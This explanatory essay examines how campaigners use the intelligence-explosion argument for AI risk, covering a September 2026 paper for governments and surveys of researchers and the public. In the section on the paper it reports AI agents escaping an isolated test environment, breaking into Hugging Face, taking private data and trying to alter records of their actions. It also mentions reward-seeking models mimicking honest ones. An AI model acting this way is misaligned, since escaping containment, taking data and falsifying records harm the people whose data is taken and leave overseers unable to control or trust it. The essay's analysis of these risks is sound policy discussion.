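> Companies already use AI for a growing share of the work needed to build better AI. At some point AI may do all of it as well as people can, though nobody knows when. Each new system might then help build the next one sooner, unless the remaining improvements get too hard or computing power runs short. If that continued, years of progress could happen in months, and AI could far surpass people at many tasks. Such systems might take great power, or people might hand it to them. Nobody can yet reliably check what they would aim for. There might be little time to correct mistakes, so people should solve that problem first or decide not to go ahead.

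The opening sentence is about the present, so a doubtful listener can look up the evidence for it. The second sentence, claim 1, compares AI with people at a particular job without calling AI "smarter". The word "all" matters because people would still be needed if AI couldn't do one essential task.

The word "unless" introduces the two main obstacles to claims 2 and 3, diminishing returns and scarce compute. A listener who thinks either is likely to be decisive can stop there and will have understood the argument correctly. The next sentence defines "fast" as years of progress in months, on the condition that the feedback continues. It is limited to "many tasks" because progress might stay concentrated in work that computers can check.

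The sentence about power covers both a takeover and a gradual loss of control, but it leaves out the people who own the systems. That omission is the biggest gap in this version. If someone asks "but wouldn't the company be in charge?", the speaker should concede that obedient AI could give a few people enormous power.

"Nobody can yet reliably check" is deliberately weaker than saying that the systems' values will be bad. Developers have had some success in training models to behave well, but a model optimizing for high scores can give the same answers as an honest one. Listeners can accept this claim without accepting the one about power, or the reverse, because the two are in separate sentences.

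The last sentence gives the deadline, which is only as certain as the sentence about speed. It also mentions the option of not going ahead, so that the listener doesn't think an intelligence explosion is inevitable.

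## Why campaigners use the argument, and whether it persuades

Campaigners who want strangers to care about AI risk could begin with lost jobs, cyberattacks or chatbots that harm children. These are all easier to picture than an intelligence explosion, and some are already happening. Campaigners who choose the intelligence explosion usually do so because it covers things the other topics leave out.

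The argument gives campaigners a way to explain why AI development might not stop at human level. Many people imagine that level as the end of the process, after which machines do people's jobs and little else changes. The argument also offers a reason to prepare now instead of waiting for a clear warning. Finally, it explains why the values of AI systems matter, since the aims of a system that far surpasses people could affect everyone.

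The argument also lets campaigners lead into a request. The feedback-cycle pitch from LessWrong ends with the speaker describing their own part in the research effort, which invites the listener to ask how to help. When the listener is a politician, the same reasoning leads to a request for oversight of AI companies.

One participant in that LessWrong discussion doubted that telling ordinary people achieves anything. They argued that if households are polluting the groundwater, it helps to tell everyone, because each household can stop. They thought dangerous AI was more like nuclear war, a problem that a few people work on full-time, so telling a mother-in-law that the world is doomed won't help. The person who had asked for advice replied that politicians care more when voters do, and that people deserve a say in their own future. The disagreement is partly about what the speaker is asking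 for. Alignment research needs a fairly small number of skilled recruits, while a new law may need millions of mildly interested voters, and an argument that persuades one group may fail with the other.

The pitch's writer also advises speakers to begin by taking a real interest in whatever the other person knows well. (A supermarket worker once taught the writer about logistics and how automation had changed staff training.) Most people eventually ask what the speaker is interested in, and only then should the speaker give the pitch. After that, the listener leads the conversation, while the speaker gives quick, honest answers and notes any question that was too hard. The writer wouldn't press the subject on someone who never asks.

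This is good advice for discussing almost any topic, and it suits this argument particularly well because listeners can ask about whatever the pitch leaves out. The writer admits that the method depends on having good answers to the first few objections.

The writer reports that listeners very often seem to take the concerns seriously, and that a fair number later join the effort, but gives no figures. The writer also recommends an "A/B tested" pitch, but doesn't describe how it was compared with another version. People who ask about a speaker's interests are already curious, and polite listeners may seem more convinced than they are. The method may well work, but one enthusiast's impressions aren't enough to establish how often.

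### The September 2026 paper

The argument's most prominent use in 2026 was in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for governments published on 28 September by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy at the University of Cambridge. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

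They begin with the growing share of research that AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. The authors estimate that once AI systems reach the level of the best researchers, a leading company could run enough copies to equal millions of them. In *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a detailed account in Chinese, Dong (2026) adds that the copies could all improve at once whenever the company improved the underlying model, whereas people have to be trained one by one.

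Dong reports that the authors cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research, drawn from three areas of AI research. If AI took over all the research and returns of this size continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

That calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. The earlier worked cases assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency took six months and that *λ*, the allowance for duplicated effort, was 0.6. On those assumptions, the pace of progress takes nearly seven years to rise tenfold if the returns are 1.2, and about two and a half years if they are 1.9. For the rise to take a year and a half, progress has to start faster or researchers have to duplicate less of one another's work. Both are plausible, and millions of new researchers could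 make the start very fast, but high returns alone don't guarantee either.

The authors don't claim that an explosion is certain, or that one has begun. According to Dong, they acknowledge that productivity gains from AI have not clearly crossed the threshold for explosive growth. They also list obstacles that could prevent it, including scarce compute, diminishing returns and training runs that can take three months or more. High-quality natural data may not meet demand after 2028, and it is unclear whether artificial data can replace it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, adds that some of the work is difficult to automate.

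The authors think an explosion could bring cures and other benefits years sooner. But AI could change faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine. A small lead in AI could also become decisive and weaken the checks that countries, companies and branches of government place on one another.

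They also warn that people could lose control of AI systems, and cite a real incident. OpenAI had told about 1,200 of its internal agents to run a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment. The agents coordinated through a temporary message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They took private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

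The requests to governments fall under three headings in GovAI's summary of the paper. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

- **Finding out what is happening.** Governments should place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast it progresses, how companies divide their research spending and whether AI makes important research decisions.
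- **Being able to slow or stop it.** Governments should set safety requirements and a speed limit on growth in AI capabilities, and be able to shut down dangerous experiments. They should also develop ways to verify international agreements, so that a country can slow down without fear of falling behind.
- **Preparing for the effects.** Governments should make sure that AI follows the law, help citizens and public bodies to challenge harmful uses, and draw up emergency plans for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, mass job losses and loss of control.

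People who present the short argument to newcomers usually conclude by asking for work on the values of future AI systems, while the September paper's requests are mostly for information and ways to slow AI development. A government could adopt most of these requests without deciding whether AI systems have values at all. Many would also be useful if AI progress only doubled in speed, so policymakers don't have to settle the debate about returns before acting on them.

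Journalists lost some of the paper's caution when they shortened it. In GovAI's summary, automated research "could lead to" an intelligence explosion. Olson first writes that, according to the authors, self-improving models "will create" one, and only later that they consider it far from certain.

### Reasons not to lead with it

The argument sounds like science fiction, which can put off experts as well as the public. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a doctoral student says that someone who raises such scenarios in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The student adds that people in Silicon Valley discuss them freely. A Chinese professor describes meeting similar disbelief when posting about the subject on the social network Weibo.

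*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives psychological reasons for this resistance. People avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias, and the paper says they therefore misjudge recursive self-improvement. If this is right, the explosion is unusually hard to explain, because a listener who expects linear growth won't see why the deadline could be close.

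Campaigners can reply that an idea may sound like fiction and still be true, and that this one has become less strange. Major AI companies now discuss automated research in public, and campaigners can point to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. That incident shows that AI agents can evade their developers' controls, but it doesn't make the explosion itself more familiar. It supports the worry about AI systems' aims much more than the claim that they will improve themselves ever faster.

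Another reason to start elsewhere is that people can understand the danger without the intelligence explosion argument. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about recursive self-improvement, and increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade without any software feedback loop, as long as it can do much of human researchers' work. People would have to deal with powerful systems and rapid change with or without such a loop.

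A campaigner who leads with the intelligence explosion also has to defend the argument's most disputed step. Smith summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went from weak to superhuman at mathematics in a few years, and that AI research also has many problems whose answers can be checked. Few newcomers can judge this dispute. Those who side with Garicano and Imas may wrongly dismiss the risk of losing control of AI along with the explosion.

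The best reply to this is that the explosion explains why there is a deadline for making AI safe. Without a deadline, a listener can sensibly say that developers should fix each problem when it appears, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. But a campaigner can still wait to mention the explosion until the listener understands why powerful AI with the wrong aims would be dangerous. The feedback loop then makes the case more urgent for listeners who accept it, but the case doesn't depend on it.

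The argument may also persuade people to do the opposite of what campaigners want. Someone who believes the first country to automate AI research could gain a decisive lead, but isn't worried about controlling the systems, has a reason to want their own country to get there first. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* includes a group of recommendations headed "Extend the US AI lead". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, about how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence. The September authors share the worry, and warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict.

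Campaigners probably couldn't prevent this by keeping quiet. Competition with China is already part of the debate, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. The documents that recommend an American lead also recommend research on verifying agreements, so belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't have to lead only to a race.

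The more important reply is that winning a race to build a system that nobody can control would not benefit the winner. A listener who hears the whole argument therefore has much less reason to hurry than one who hears only about speed and power. A campaigner who wants to avoid encouraging a race should not drop the part about values to save time. This reply becomes weaker if developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, because the winner would then gain the power they were racing for.

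### The charge of commercial interest

The argument suits AI companies because it implies that whoever leads in AI research could be worth far more than any ordinary software business. A company that says its product may soon transform the world is also advertising it. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made this point about the leading companies, which depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate.

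Campaigners acknowledge that company insiders have an incentive to create hype. Hastings-Woodhouse tells readers to be skeptical of insiders' predictions for this reason, but replies that people outside the companies expect similar things. Hinton and Bengio, for instance, both think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years.

That reply is better evidence that the worry is sincere than that it is accurate. Independent experts have less to gain from hype, but they rely on much of the same evidence. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2025 workshop on automated research, says information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. If a company publishes its most impressive results but not its failures, those results can mislead an honest outsider. METR's visit to Anthropic only partly addressed this problem, because of the redactions.

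The September paper has several authors who work for companies that could profit from the belief that AI is about to improve itself. Dawn Song, another author, is vice president of AI research at Meta as well as a professor at Berkeley. But the authors ask for auditors inside those companies, compulsory reports and a speed limit, which would not obviously help the companies sell software. Ortutay and Sanders also report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

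A sceptic can answer that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or that companies warning about a product's dangers are also boasting about its power. These motives are possible but don't make the argument false. A drug company's financial interest is a reason to want an independent trial of its drug, but it doesn't show that the drug fails. The equivalent here is independent access to data about automated research, which is the first thing the September authors request. People who think the companies are exaggerating have as much reason to support that request as people who believe them.

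### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in the industry or from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what the obstacles were and how to respond.

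Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but in sixteen interviews, researchers doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, such as limited compute. Many therefore thought the possibility deserved serious attention without being convinced that it would happen.

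Their reasons for concern were also less dramatic than the short argument. Eighteen of them saw automated research as making other AI risks worse, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen worried that society would fall behind. These concerns depend on rapid progress, but a person can hold them without expecting one system to take over the world or one set of values to govern the future.

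Company researchers tended to see a fairly clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers attributed the difference to their closer experience with the technology, and one described watching earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed to the companies' commercial incentives, and others noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. These explanations could all be partly true, so the difference doesn't show which group is better informed.

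The interviews are much better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many are on each side, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including a training programme in AI alignment. People with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept. Field also developed the categories alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

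Larger surveys asked about the argument more directly. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave machine-learning researchers a short version that included the tenfold speed-up within five years mentioned earlier. The group asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In each survey, about half the researchers thought it was at least roughly as likely as not to be so.

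Those answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before AI agents did much research. The short version also left out the control and values of the systems, so agreeing with it did not mean agreeing with the whole argument. A survey that asks people only once what they think can't show whether the argument changed anyone's mind.

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several short introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field over more philosophical ones. This was a small pilot, and the pieces differed in many ways, but it suggests that engineers may respond better to details about training and experiments than to a story about a machine that designs better machines.

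### What moves the public

In 2024 AI Impacts ran four informal polls of the American public, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a severe loss of power. They then read an argument for AI risk, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. As a control, some people read an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

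In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People rated the music argument among the three most compelling, although it gave no reason to expect a disaster. This casts serious doubt on the ratings, since people seem to have been judging something other than whether an argument supported its conclusion.

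One of the arguments that raised estimates the most was about speed. AI Impacts explains it with the game of Tetris, in which the pieces fall faster and faster until the player can no longer keep up. If AI sped up events in the same way, people's responses might get worse until they lost control. This is the closest of the arguments to the intelligence explosion, but it applies whatever the cause of the speedup, so it doesn't require AI systems that build better ones.

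The ranking deserves little weight. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument would have had about 45 readers on average. If a typical argument followed the overall pattern, about nine of its readers raised their estimates and seven lowered them. Two or three people changing their answers by chance could easily move an argument several places.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on famous names. However, the estimate it quoted may explain the result. A commenter pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the risk of extinction, while participants had started with an average of 24%. Some may have lowered their answers to get closer to the experts.

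In an earlier round, AI Impacts included counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. A campaigner who explains diminishing returns may therefore persuade fewer people than one who doesn't. But listeners who have already heard the main objections might be harder to talk out of their concern later, which the polls didn't test.

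Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, ran a larger test on 20 and 21 October 2025. They surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

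Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. They saw every message about three times on average. This method prevents people from giving everything a high score. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth.

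This is fairly strong evidence about what to put first in a campaign for the general public, but weaker evidence about whether the intelligence explosion argument persuades. The scores only compare the 18 messages with one another, so they don't show how moving any message was on its own. Existential risk also covers many arguments, so a low average for the theme doesn't show how well a particular explanation of it would do. The test also didn't measure whether people thought a message was true, which is what matters to someone trying to recruit researchers.

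Public opinion may also have moved since then. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although they were more worried about people using AI to harm others. A week later, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold all these opinions without having heard of recursive self-improvement, so a campaign for oversight may not need to explain it.

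Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports that conclusion. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they respond to each part of a message. In the first round, participants supported six policies on AI safety whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

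The catastrophic risks were harder to convey. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and the future risks no longer seemed implausible to them. The script worked best when it started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, then the possible catastrophes and finally the rules that could prevent them.

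Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The new version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising. So the incident may not be the only reason the new version did better, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Still, the result gives campaigners a practical way to deal with the science-fiction problem. They can admit the resemblance and then describe something that happened. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, but the resemblance didn't stop them from taking the risk seriously.

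Some conservative men in the focus groups feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that people who raise China as an objection do not always want faster AI development.

A more hopeful result comes from a pilot by Noah Wilson, described in *Effective AI Outreach*. Participants spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Of those who read an explainer about superintelligence, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned. Participants reported these changes themselves, immediately after reading material meant to persuade them. AI Impacts instead asked people for a number before and after,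 and most people's numbers didn't change. The two studies used different materials and questions, but the contrast is a good reason to doubt that three minutes of reading would change the minds of four people in five.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these results shows whether the intelligence explosion argument persuades people better than another argument for the same conclusion. Campaigners who lead with it and critics who advise against it both rely on experience, general psychology and tests of related ideas.

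Some studies have come closer in design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that predicts an intelligence explosion, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the readings differed in author, style and subject as well as in argument, so one could have been more persuasive because it was more vivid, whatever its argument.

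*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The survey measured the effect of a whole evening of argument and discussion, so it can't show which part changed people's minds. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk may also respond differently from a stranger at a party.

A proper test would give each newcomer one of two explanations of the same length by the same writer. Both would describe powerful AI systems whose aims might be wrong, but only one would add that the systems could speed up their own development. Researchers would ask readers about each of the five claims separately, their support for particular policies and their interest in working on the problem, then repeat the questions a few weeks later. They would need far more people than AI Impacts had. If one version led 20% of readers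 to raise their estimate of the risk and the other led 15% to do so, a study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
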